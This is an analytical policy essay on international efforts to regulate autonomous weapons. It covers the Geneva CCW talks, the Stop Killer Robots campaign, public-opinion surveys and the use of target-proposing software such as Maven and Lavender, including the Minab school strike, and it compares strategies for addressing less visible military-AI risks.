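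Leaving the CCW would also strain small foreign ministries, which would have to follow two sets of talks if the larger European states stayed behind. But threatening to leave may give treaty supporters leverage. Russia told the September meeting that discussing the subject in other forums would be "counterproductive", so it evidently prefers talks in which it has a veto. Treaty supporters could use this by setting a deadline, such as the end of 2027, after which they would take the unfinished text to the General Assembly. The threat would work only if they had a host, money and enough committed states to carry it out.

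### Voluntary commitments

Governments can agree on voluntary commitments much faster than on binding ones. In February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, the United States presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Endorsing governments promise, among other things, to conduct legal reviews, test systems rigorously, train their users and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The State Department listed 58 endorsing states in late 2024, including Britain, France and Germany but not China, India or Russia.

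The declaration goes further than the Geneva text in some respects, though it does not prohibit anything. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, and it asks senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses. The first version also included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that provision before other countries endorsed the text in November 2023.

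The REAIM summits began with wider participation. About 60 countries, including China and the United States, supported a call to action in The Hague. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, Reuters reported, and both China and the United States declined. Voluntary rules therefore do not guarantee broad membership, even when they require little of governments.

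There is little public evidence that these commitments have changed what armies do. The American declaration closely resembles policies the Pentagon already had, so the United States could endorse it without changing much. Endorsing governments do not have to publish their reviews or report on their progress. The declaration is loose enough that the United States did not violate it by refusing to accept "human control" in March 2026.

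Voluntary work is most promising where states already want the result. In September, the United States and India both proposed that governments compare how they apply the law or the agreed elements at home. An army might learn from another's failed test and fix its own drones, and a small country that has never reviewed an autonomous weapon could copy a procedure that works. Governments have so far promised only to discuss their procedures, but if they published them before and after the comparisons, it would be fairly easy to find out whether they had learned from each other.

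## How do campaigns win public support, and does it change policy?

Supporters of a treaty have tried to make it politically damaging for governments to refuse one. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, has led this effort since 2013.

### Borrowing from the mine campaign

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report against autonomous weapons. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who studies how advocacy groups choose their causes, called the report a watershed on the blog Duck of Minerva. She had found that the involvement of Human Rights Watch and the ICRC best explained why some weapons campaigns became prominent and others stayed marginal.

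The campaign against autonomous weapons went public on 23 April 2013, when a human-shaped robot walked across Parliament Square in London handing out bumper stickers. It took much of its approach from the campaign that had won the ban on anti-personnel mines. According to *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (Horowitz and Macdonald, 2017), ten organisations founded the new coalition, and several of them had worked on the mine campaign, as had leading figures such as Mary Wareham and Jody Williams. The coalition had 64 member groups by late 2017 and 160 by May 2020.

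Campaigners also repeated their central message about mines, saying that robots, too, cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. When Human Rights Watch wrote to Russell for support in February 2013, it raised the possibility that robots would accidentally target children playing with toy guns.

Other parts of the mine campaign were harder to copy. It had photographs of people who had lost limbs, casualty figures from field hospitals, and the support of Princess Diana. The campaign against autonomous weapons had no victims to show, but it had a memorable name, which newspapers tended to illustrate with a picture of the Terminator. It also had the support of scientists. In 2015, 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed an open letter in support of a ban.

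Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *'Targeting Lethal Weapons'*, find it puzzling that campaigners chose this cause, which had no victims, no simple message and no government sponsor. They explain the choice by the careers of a small group of professional campaigners, who move between organisations and favour issues that suit their expertise. This may well be part of the explanation. But people who cared only about the cause would also have reused methods that had worked before, so we can't infer anyone's motives from the resemblance between the campaigns.

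The methods have changed somewhat since. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, draws on interviews with 14 campaigners, several of them from Stop Killer Robots. It advises campaigns to focus less on diplomats in Geneva and New York and more on officials and voters at home, and to explain how disarmament serves national security as well as civilians.

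### The comparison with lasers and mines

Rosert and Sauer, who support regulation, offer the most careful criticism of the campaign's strategy. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), they compare the campaign with the efforts that led to the bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, looking at how campaigners described the issue, which actors they won over, and which institution they used.

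| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous weapons in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | A familiar and dreaded injury; "blinding is cruel" | Pictures of victims and data on casualties; "mines maim civilians" | No typical injury or iconic picture; autonomy is a function that almost any weapon could have |
| Actors | The ICRC persuaded officials through expert meetings; Sweden and France led, and the United States changed sides | More than a thousand organisations; Canada led | A broad coalition, but only 30 supporting states and no leading one |
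| Institution | The CCW, after years of preparation | A separate process with voting by two-thirds majority | The CCW, where any state can block a decision |

Rosert and Sauer concluded that the campaign had copied the right methods for winning over actors but the wrong ones for the other two factors. The term "killer robots" made the subject sound futuristic and therefore less urgent. A ban needs a clear line between bad weapons and acceptable ones, and autonomy does not provide one. Too few states supported a separate treaty. They recommended an appeal to human dignity, a positive duty to keep human control instead of a ban, and majority voting inside the CCW.

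The CCW still had no mandate to negotiate a treaty in November 2026, which fits their forecast. Their explanation has held up less well. Following earlier research, they wrote that about a third of all states, including influential ones, must support a new norm before others rush to join. By November 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, about half the world's total and far more than they had thought likely. The campaign still lacks the support of influential states and a government willing to do what Canada did for mines.

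The remedies Rosert and Sauer proposed have not clearly worked better. By 2019 the campaign had begun to call for a duty of human control, and it now asks for a mix of prohibitions and regulation. Yet in March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control". Rosert and Sauer point out that the convention does not require consensus, but states that benefit from a veto have little reason to give it up.

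In 2017, Horowitz and Macdonald named three obstacles to the campaign against autonomous weapons: nobody agreed on a definition, the weapons had no known victims, and armed forces might find them valuable. The first two have shrunk, since states agreed on a working description in September 2026 and the Zaporizhzhia strike in July killed three people. The war in Ukraine has made the third larger. The talks still stalled, which suggests that military value mattered most, as Horowitz and Macdonald suspected it might.

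Both of the older campaigns that Rosert and Sauer studied succeeded, so their comparison cannot show whether failed campaigns had the same strengths. Rosert and Sauer also acknowledge that they cannot rank the factors by importance. Governments did, however, agree to ban blinding lasers without a mass campaign, and the ICRC persuaded them largely through technical, medical and legal expertise.

### Indiscriminate weapons or undignified deaths

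*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, a separate article by Rosert and Sauer, examines the campaign's main legal argument, that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. The argument would not apply to a future weapon that could distinguish them well. It also implies that it is acceptable for machines to kill soldiers as long as civilians are safe, and it encourages governments to settle for limits on use, such as allowing the weapons only on the high seas.

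An appeal to dignity still applies if the software becomes more accurate, and it covers soldiers as well as civilians. Critics object that dignity has no agreed definition. Rosert and Sauer answer that the law of war relies on "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering", which are also vague.

In 2012 a reader of Carpenter's post on *Losing Humanity* called the focus on protecting civilians "a weak foundation" that would lead to endless arguments about what AI can do. Carpenter answered that experienced campaigners choose the argument most likely to persuade a particular audience, and she expected protecting civilians to appeal to military officers and lawyers.

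The dignity argument has had little effect on governments that want the weapons. The Geneva group's 2018 report listed ten possible guiding principles, of which five were legal and none mentioned dignity. In September 2026 the group dropped ethical considerations from its text. The American and British delegations have claimed that autonomy will make strikes more precise. A delegation that makes this claim has to defend it if others dispute it on legal grounds, but it can simply disagree about dignity.

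Russell tried a third approach. He doubted that moral arguments would persuade governments that distrust each other's morals, so in Geneva in 2015 he appealed to their self-interest. He warned that small autonomous weapons would become cheap weapons of mass destruction. By his own account, this made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and British, whom he most needed to convince.

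The legal argument still holds for now, since nobody has shown that software can reliably recognise a soldier who is surrendering. A campaign can use both arguments, and Rosert and Sauer do not ask it to drop either. But relying on the legal argument alone is risky, because it depends on a technical weakness that engineers are working to remove.

### What people say when pollsters ask

Public opinion has legal as well as political significance. The Martens Clause, a provision of the law of war, protects people in cases that no treaty covers by referring to "the dictates of the public conscience". Campaigners cite polls as evidence of those dictates.

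| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, 2013 | 1,000 Americans | The trend towards completely autonomous weapons in war | 55% opposed |
| Ipsos, 2017 | Adults in 23 countries | Use of autonomous weapons in war | 56% opposed |
| Ipsos, 2018 | Adults in 26 countries | The same | 61% opposed, 22% in favour |
| YouGov, 2018 | Germans | Handing control of weapons in war to AI | 71% opposed |
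| Ipsos, 2020 | Adults in 28 countries | The same as in 2017 and 2018 | 61% opposed |

Carpenter (2013) reports in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* that people with military ties were more opposed to these weapons than the general public, and active-duty troops most of all. People with more education and those who followed the news closely were also more opposed, so ignorance of the subject does not explain the opposition.

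In its international surveys, the polling company Ipsos told people that autonomous weapons would choose and attack targets without human intervention, unlike the drones of the day, and then asked how they felt about using such weapons in war. In 2018 two thirds of opponents said that the weapons would cross a moral line. The apparent rise in opposition since 2017 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the list of countries changed. Ipsos also surveyed people online, which in poorer countries mostly reaches educated city dwellers. If education increases opposition there, as it did in Carpenter's survey, the opposition figures for those countries are probably too high.

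All these surveys asked about the weapons without giving people a reason to want them. The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested the effect of such reasons in two experiments, reported in Horowitz (2016), *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*. He randomly assigned Americans different scenarios, so that differences in their answers would reflect the scenario and not the person. They were much more willing to use autonomous weapons if doing so would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them if other countries or armed groups were doing so. At a talk covered by The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he said that people's moral qualms would "go away" if adversaries already had the technology.

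Carpenter objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), where he called her original survey path-breaking and accepted that it had shown widespread opposition. Much depends on what "conscience" means. If people drop a moral objection as soon as it puts them at a disadvantage, they may not have held it very firmly. But a question about the safety of their own soldiers prompts people to consider their side's interests, which is not obviously the same as considering what is right.

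The experiments also complicate Rosert and Sauer's case for dignity. Many people's support for the dignity argument apparently depends on what the weapons achieve, although the argument itself logically does not.

Films may affect opinion as well. In a survey experiment published in 2018, Kevin Young and Carpenter asked American adults about autonomous weapons and the science fiction they had watched. Those who had seen more frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to the weapons, and the link was stronger when the researchers reminded people of such films before asking for their views. Only the reminder was randomly assigned, so people who dislike armed robots for other reasons might enjoy these films more. Opponents of a ban could use the finding to dismiss public concern as fantasy, which would be unfair to the active-duty troops in Carpenter's survey, who presumably had better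 reasons for their views than films.

The Ipsos figures all predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and opinion may have changed since. In a European Commission survey of February 2026, which the Harvard clinic cites, 68 percent of Europeans said their country was under threat and 74 percent wanted to maintain or increase defence spending. The survey did not ask about autonomous weapons, but a sense of threat reduced opposition to them in Horowitz's experiments. Researchers know less about attitudes to other military AI, such as software that proposes targets, because most of the public debate has been about killer robots.

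### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

Russell found that the Terminator misled people into thinking of conscious machines that hate humanity. To show the danger he had described in Geneva, he worked with a production company and the Future of Life Institute on the short film *Slaughterbots*. In it, the head of an arms company presents a tiny drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the person's skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill American politicians and university students in several countries.

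The film was first shown at the CCW in November 2017 and soon had millions of views. Some of Russell's colleagues thought its sales presentation was real. The Russian ambassador angrily asked why the meeting was discussing science fiction, since such weapons "cannot exist for another 25 or 30 years". If the Ukrainian evidence from Zaporizhzhia is right, less than nine years later Russia itself used a drone that picked its own target, though it was much larger and cruder than the drones in the film.

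Paul Scharre, who helped to write the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, made a more serious criticism. The excerpt published as CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) grants that the film "works great" as propaganda but says that it fails as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions to which he objected:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
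- There is no effective defence against them.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought even chicken wire could stop the drones in the film. He accepted that terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, but thought this technology was already too common for anyone to stop.

Russell and his colleagues replied in a piece that *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes at length. They pointed out that the Switchblade, a small American loitering munition designed to kill people, was already in mass production. They expected small groups to gain the most from autonomous weapons, because a few people could launch any number of them. They were also sceptical about defences, writing that British countermeasures during the Blitz were at most 1.5 percent effective after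 nine months and 40,000 German bomber sorties.

The war in Ukraine has shown both sides to be partly right. Russell and colleagues were right about mass production, as Ukraine alone now makes small armed drones by the million. They expected numbers to soar once the weapons became autonomous, but production soared while people still steered nearly all of them. Armies use the drones mostly against soldiers and vehicles, but in May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians around Kherson and killed almost 150. The operators watched their victims on video, so human control did not prevent these attacks.

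Scharre was right that defences exist. Jamming stops many drones, and soldiers hang nets, similar to chicken wire, over roads and positions. But drone makers have responded with fibre-optic cables and terminal guidance, and people in a city cannot live under nets. Scharre was discussing defences against a particular tiny drone, and drones like it are still not in mass use.

Terrorists have not carried out anything like the attacks in the film. The nearest parallel is a state operation in June 2025, when Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases thousands of kilometres apart with 117 drones it had smuggled into the country and hidden in lorries. The operation makes it harder to dismiss coordinated attacks with small drones as unrealistic, but it took a capable intelligence service about 18 months to prepare, and its targets were parked aircraft. So far Scharre has been more accurate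 about terrorists, and Russell and colleagues have been more accurate about how quickly the weapons would spread.

### Has public support moved any government?

Campaigners have clearly influenced what governments discuss. According to Rosert and Sauer, governments agree almost unanimously that civil society brought the subject of autonomous weapons to the United Nations. It is much harder to show that public support has changed what a government is willing to give up.

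Timing alone can be misleading evidence of a campaign's influence. The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomous weapons on 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, which was too soon for the directive to have been written in response. Votes are weak evidence too. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, but most of the states in favour have no such weapons to give up.

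Better evidence would be a case where a government made a sacrifice after public pressure, such as cancelling a weapon its armed forces wanted, and officials said or wrote in government records that the pressure was the reason. No autonomous weapons programme is publicly known to have ended for this reason. Researchers could also compare countries with similar armies and enemies but different levels of public opposition.

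Belgium is perhaps the most favourable case. Its parliament called for a ban in July 2018, and in 2026 Belgium was one of the seven sponsors of quick treaty talks. Its position did change, but this took years, and Belgium is not a major developer of these weapons. The case also does not show whether politicians were following voters or had been persuaded directly by campaigners.

Germany and France are harder tests of whether public support changes policy because they have more to lose. German governing parties have promised since 2013 to work for a ban, and President Macron said in 2018 that he was "dead against" autonomous weapons. Yet neither country insisted on a binding treaty in September 2026. Both governments evidently find it useful to express the public's view, but neither has given up much for it.

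The United States and Russia voted against the resolution of October 2026, although Ipsos had found that majorities in both countries opposed autonomous weapons. Russia's government has little to fear from voters on this subject. American leaders face elections, but people who tell a pollster they oppose the weapons may not think about them when they vote. Public opinion probably won't change American policy unless a candidate loses support over autonomous weapons, or at least believes that he might.

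Persuading a few officials can sometimes achieve more than winning public support. American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons would become cheap and widespread, and Nixon renounced them in 1969 after concluding that they would make the United States less safe. Russell hopes for a similar change of mind about small autonomous weapons. But Nixon gave up a weapon that his armed forces could manage without, and he already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Drones are becoming more useful to armies every year, so officials now have to weigh the same warning against what officers see working in Ukraine.

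## Do popular rules neglect the less visible risks?

A rule against machines that kill people is easy to explain and has many supporters. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. But such a rule may not cover accidental escalation, automation bias or software that proposes targets for people to approve. Pursuing it may also use up attention and goodwill that governments could have devoted to those risks.

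Leaving a risk out of a popular rule does harm only if the campaign for that rule makes a rule on the omitted risk less likely. Suppose the campaign has a probability *p* of producing a rule that prevents harm *B*. It also changes the probability of a wider rule, which would prevent harm *W*, by *d*, which can be positive or negative. Ignoring its running costs, the campaign does more good than harm if *pB* + *dW* > 0. With invented figures of *p* = 0.2, *B* = 10 and *W* = 100, the campaign is worthwhile unless it lowers the chance of the wider rule by more than 2 percentage points. Nobody has measured *d*, and most of the disagreement is about whether it is positive or negative.

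### How target-proposing software works

Armies already use target-proposing software on a large scale, and most proposed rules on autonomous weapons do not apply to it. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir built for the Pentagon's Project Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works, partly from unpublished company documents:

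1. The system gathers drone video, satellite images, radar data and intercepted signals on one map. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed it from 179 sources.
2. Image-recognition software marks possible targets, and analysts confirm or correct the labels.
3. A user selects a target, and the software ranks the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

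Language models have added to this since late 2024. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can ask for a list of missile batteries or senior officers, ranked by importance, and get a new one within minutes of a damage report. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, citing the Guardian, adds that the system recommends weapons and evaluates the legal grounds for a strike. A person can reject any of these suggestions, but the ranking affects what he looks at first, and he may never consider an object that the software didn't mark.

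The public learns little about how militaries use AI to find targets. In February 2024, when the US military's Maven AI program was almost seven years old, an American official said that it had helped to identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, calls this the first such public statement about individual strikes.

### Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to the magazine, the Israeli army knew that about 10 percent of the names were mistakes, which would be up to 3,700 people. The army replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each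 target independently.

Israel does not deny using software in its targeting. Reuters reports in *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*, published by KSL, that Israel has used AI systems to identify targets in Gaza, and quotes Israel's mission in Geneva as saying that it uses data technologies in full accordance with international law. The dispute is over how much people checked the targets. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders have no records to test either account.

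Founders Pledge writes that AI let Israel identify and strike targets hundreds of times faster than before. The claim probably comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli army chief, who said in 2023 that one program produced 100 targets a day, compared with 50 a year previously. That rate is 730 times as high, but it counts proposed targets rather than strikes, and it compares days of fighting with ordinary years.

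### Iran and the school in Minab

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, an average of one every minute and a half. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. The White House counted 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. It is less clear how many of these the software proposed. The Washington Post reported hundreds of suggested targets, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives roughly 1,000 for the first day, which may be the number of strikes. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Al-Monitor's *AI war five things to know about Project Maven* (2026).

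On that first day, American missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. For years, satellite images had shown a playground and walls separating the school from the compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* explains that an analyst noted some of the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

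Early reports mostly cleared the software. In March officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources. Bloomberg later reported that the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry had found several causes, including old imagery, flawed intelligence and too much reliance on AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Officials also mentioned cuts in civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to check targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was at fault.

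These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In each, people left a wrong record in place, and Bloomberg's account adds a reason why nobody caught it. If staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir says was not its job, this was automation bias across a whole organisation, even if the software worked as designed. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir has since built tools to look for such inconsistencies. How much each cause contributed will remain uncertain at least until the Pentagon publishes its report.

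More accurate image recognition probably would not have saved the school at Minab, because the missiles hit the building that planners had chosen, and the planners were wrong about what it was. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven was correct less than 30 percent of the time. Those figures are old, and they measure object recognition rather than knowledge of what a building is.

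### Why "no human intervention" leaves this out

The Geneva definition covers only systems that work without human intervention, but by March 2026 concern was growing about weapons that use AI with a person still involved, according to Al-Monitor's *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (2026). The American directive makes a similar distinction, and *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) points out that "operator" in the directive means a person. A single human approval, even one that takes 20 seconds, is therefore enough to take an attack outside the definition. The table assumes that people made the final decisions in Iran, as US Central Command maintains.

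| Rule | What it would have required before the Minab strike |
|---|---|
| Ban on all autonomous weapons | Nothing, because people approved the target |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Nothing, for the same reason, and because the target was a building |
| Human control of autonomous weapons | Nothing, although the same standard applied to all targeting might have required a better check |
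| The American political declaration of 2023 | Testing, training and senior oversight, but only as a voluntary promise |
| The existing duty of precaution | Every feasible check that the site was military |

The law of war already covered Minab. In a report to the Human Rights Council, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. But there is no rule on how people must use such software, such as how old the data may be or how much time a reviewer must have.

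Negotiators have sensible reasons for treating software that only selects targets separately from autonomous weapons. Almost every modern army uses some software to choose targets, and a definition broad enough to include it might also cover digital maps and spreadsheets. The duty of human control that Rosert and Sauer prefer to a ban would avoid this problem because it applies to critical functions in the targeting cycle, including target selection, whether the software or an officer then fires.

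The foreign-policy magazine Responsible Statecraft proposes that armies disclose their algorithms for reviews after a strike, that independent investigators have binding access, as they do after air accidents, and that a treaty establish liability for civilian harm caused by AI. All three would apply to software that proposes targets. The magazine also complains that the Geneva talks use up civil society's energy without delivering real governance. This is somewhat harsh, since the talks have produced an agreed description and a mandate, though neither would have helped anyone in Minab.

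### Founders Pledge's case for strategic risks

In 2022 Founders Pledge advised donors to look beyond killer robots to what it calls strategic risks. These include faster decisions, automation bias, accidents in complex systems and a military competition that lowers safety standards, all of which could make nuclear war or war between great powers more likely. It called the subject neglected for three reasons: the largest organisations concentrate on humanitarian harm, the few people who study the strategic risks receive even less money, and the solution with the most advocates, a formal ban, is not the most achievable.

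The evidence on funding is thin. Ruhl (2022), in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, also writes that killer robots receive much more media attention and funding, but he wrote the Founders Pledge report too, so this is not independent support. Neither summary gives funding amounts. The point about the ban concerns what can succeed, which is a separate question from neglect.

Founders Pledge recommends research on strategic risks and confidence-building measures, beginning with the few states most likely to build and use autonomous weapons. Its fund paid for unofficial dialogues between Chinese and American experts before Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Founders Pledge calls that statement the result of years of patient work. The dialogues may have helped, but their timing alone does not show that they caused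 the statement.

The argument that less visible risks get too little attention is weaker now than it was in 2022. In *AI in military decision-making*, a chapter of a Global Challenges Foundation report on global catastrophic risks, Garcia (2025) calls the use of AI in nuclear command the most serious long-term risk. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* describes how researchers have shifted from asking how armies will use AI to asking whether its use will change relations between states, though it calls the shift uneven and not completely new. Semafor reports that more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth about the use of AI in the strikes on Iran. But in 2025, Simmons-Edler and colleagues still described the effects of AI on military decision-making as understudied.

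Software that proposes targets is no longer obscure, but it took the destruction of a school to draw attention to it. Accidental escalation has had no comparable event, so the public probably still neglects it. Nobody seems to have published a recent comparison of funding. Treaty work still has donors, since The Express Tribune (2026) describes Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, as a philanthropic group.

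### Aguirre's case for a treaty as practice

Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, also worries most about escalation, but he thinks an international agreement could substantially reduce the dangers and that lesser measures probably won't. He also sees such an agreement as practice for governing artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks).

He argues that both problems tempt states and companies to race, and that a racer who fears coming second will neglect safety. Secrecy makes agreement harder in both cases. Early versions of both technologies are dangerous because they work badly, and later versions because they work well. Governments will need ways to cooperate with rivals on AGI, and he doubts that these will appear quickly or without groundwork. Bodies such as the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that sets AI standards, leave out military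 matters to make agreement easier, so they get no practice on the hardest questions.

He thought autonomous weapons were the easiest place to begin with military powers. Most AI researchers opposed an arms race in them, the public disliked them, and few companies had much money at stake. He would first prohibit weapons that are easy to abuse and of little military use to major powers, such as tiny anti-personnel drones. He would subject other autonomous weapons to rules on tracking, spread and human control.

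Readers of his argument on two internet forums raised several objections, and he answered many of them.

One reader objected that requiring a human in the loop would be too weak a rule, because he expected it to produce a man in an office who clicks "confirm" without understanding the software. He also doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between autonomous weapons and others, and wanted a workable proposal before a campaign. Aguirre answered that difficulty is no reason to give up, and that good ideas had emerged when experts with different views met to look for them. The reader's man in the office resembles the Lavender officer who spent 20 seconds on each target, so the objection looks stronger now. It is weaker against a ban on a class of weapons, which is what Aguirre wanted most.

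The same reader feared that a costly and pointless rule on military software would turn AI companies against regulators just when governments needed their help with more powerful systems. Aguirre saw no basis for assuming that goodwill is limited, and thought that each agreement makes the next one easier. But he conceded that goodwill might work like political capital, which a party can use up, and said that if the world had to choose, a sensible treaty on powerful AI would matter more.

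**Campaigners would lose trust.** Another reader objected to viral videos and strong rhetoric with little analysis. He argued that the same people work on weapons and on AI safety, so if they push for a bad rule on weapons, governments and engineers will have less reason to believe them about AGI. Aguirre replied that armed forces will adopt some policy on these weapons whether or not outsiders contribute, so the alternative to a new rule is never "no policy". He compared a treaty to the ban on biological weapons, which he considers almost entirely beneficial, rather than to the business regulation that the reader disliked. This only partly answers the objection, because campaigners can be right to take part and still lose credibility by exaggerating.

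One objection is that a treaty about warfare would be the wrong kind of practice for governing AGI if AGI came from a company that wanted to sell services or speed up science. Aguirre agreed that the precedent would then matter less, but thought it sensible to prepare for several possibilities. Another critic said that a ban would give up the chance to learn how to build military AI safely. Aguirre answered that armies could still learn from defensive and non-lethal systems, and that he meant practice in deciding together what to leave to machines.

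Events since then do not settle the argument. Twelve years of talks in Geneva have mostly given diplomats experience with a veto. The channel that China and the United States announced for AI incidents came out of a summit between their leaders, so cooperation on AI did not have to wait for a weapons treaty. There is also little sign that the talks exhausted states' goodwill, since most states voted in October 2026 for them to go further.

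Company policy is the clearest sign that the popular idea has spread. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that Anthropic's red line covered weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. That is close to the campaign's definition and has the same gap. CSIS notes that Claude powered Maven's language functions, and that the American military reportedly used it in the war with Iran.

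### Four strategies

One strategy is to win the popular ban first and widen it later. This requires governments to adopt the ban and stay interested afterwards. The campaign against mines is encouraging, because many of the same organisations and states went on to ban cluster munitions. But cluster munitions also cause visible harm, unlike the risks that a wider ban on autonomous weapons would need to cover. The 1963 treaty that ended American, British and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere, after years of public alarm about fallout, is a closer parallel. It removed the visible harm, and public pressure faded. The United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more tests underground than all their tests before the treaty. A ban on all tests followed only in 1996 and has never entered into force. A ban on killer robots could also weaken pressure for wider rules if voters concluded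 that it had solved the problem of military AI.

One option is to negotiate a single agreement covering autonomous weapons, target-proposing software and encounters between rival forces. This would work only if the same states accepted all of it and opponents could not bargain away the parts that nobody outside the negotiations understands. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the September text in Geneva lost its references to design and development, and that its scope shrank from all international law to humanitarian law alone. If a text about killer robots could not keep its technical safeguards, a longer one would probably lose more of them. The political declaration of 2023 shows that many governments will accept broad coverage when they promise little.

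It makes sense to run a public campaign and quiet expert diplomacy in parallel, though this needs separate staff and money, and officials who will talk to a rival while campaigners criticise both sides. There is decent evidence that it can be done. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban. More recently, Chinese and American experts held their dialogues during the Geneva talks, and neither effort visibly stopped the other. The danger is that a government will cite its hotline to justify refusing a treaty. Both efforts could also overlook software that proposes targets, since campaigners define their subject by the absence of a human and diplomats worry mainly about accidents between armed forces.

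One strategy is to deal with the less visible risks first. This requires governments to act without public pressure, which they are willing to do when the risk threatens them directly. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement needed no mass campaign, because the American and Soviet navies both wanted fewer collisions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues gave another reason for this strategy in 2024, when they wrote that the time to discuss full bans seemed increasingly to be past. But a safeguard that few voters know about is easy to drop. The Pentagon cut its civilian-protection staff before the war with Iran, and the cuts became a political problem only after Minab. The strategy therefore suits the risk of escalation much better than the risk that software endangers people in another country.

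Parallel work has the best record of the four, although the evidence is only one case from the Cold War and a few years of dialogue. Under this approach, no group would clearly be responsible for addressing software that proposes targets unless campaigners widened their subject. The Minab strike gives them an opening because it involves known victims and a mistake that anyone can understand, both of which the subject used to lack. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require the Pentagon to hand over its report on the strike. That is a modest demand, but it concerns the software's actual use and would give negotiators firmer evidence than anonymous accounts.
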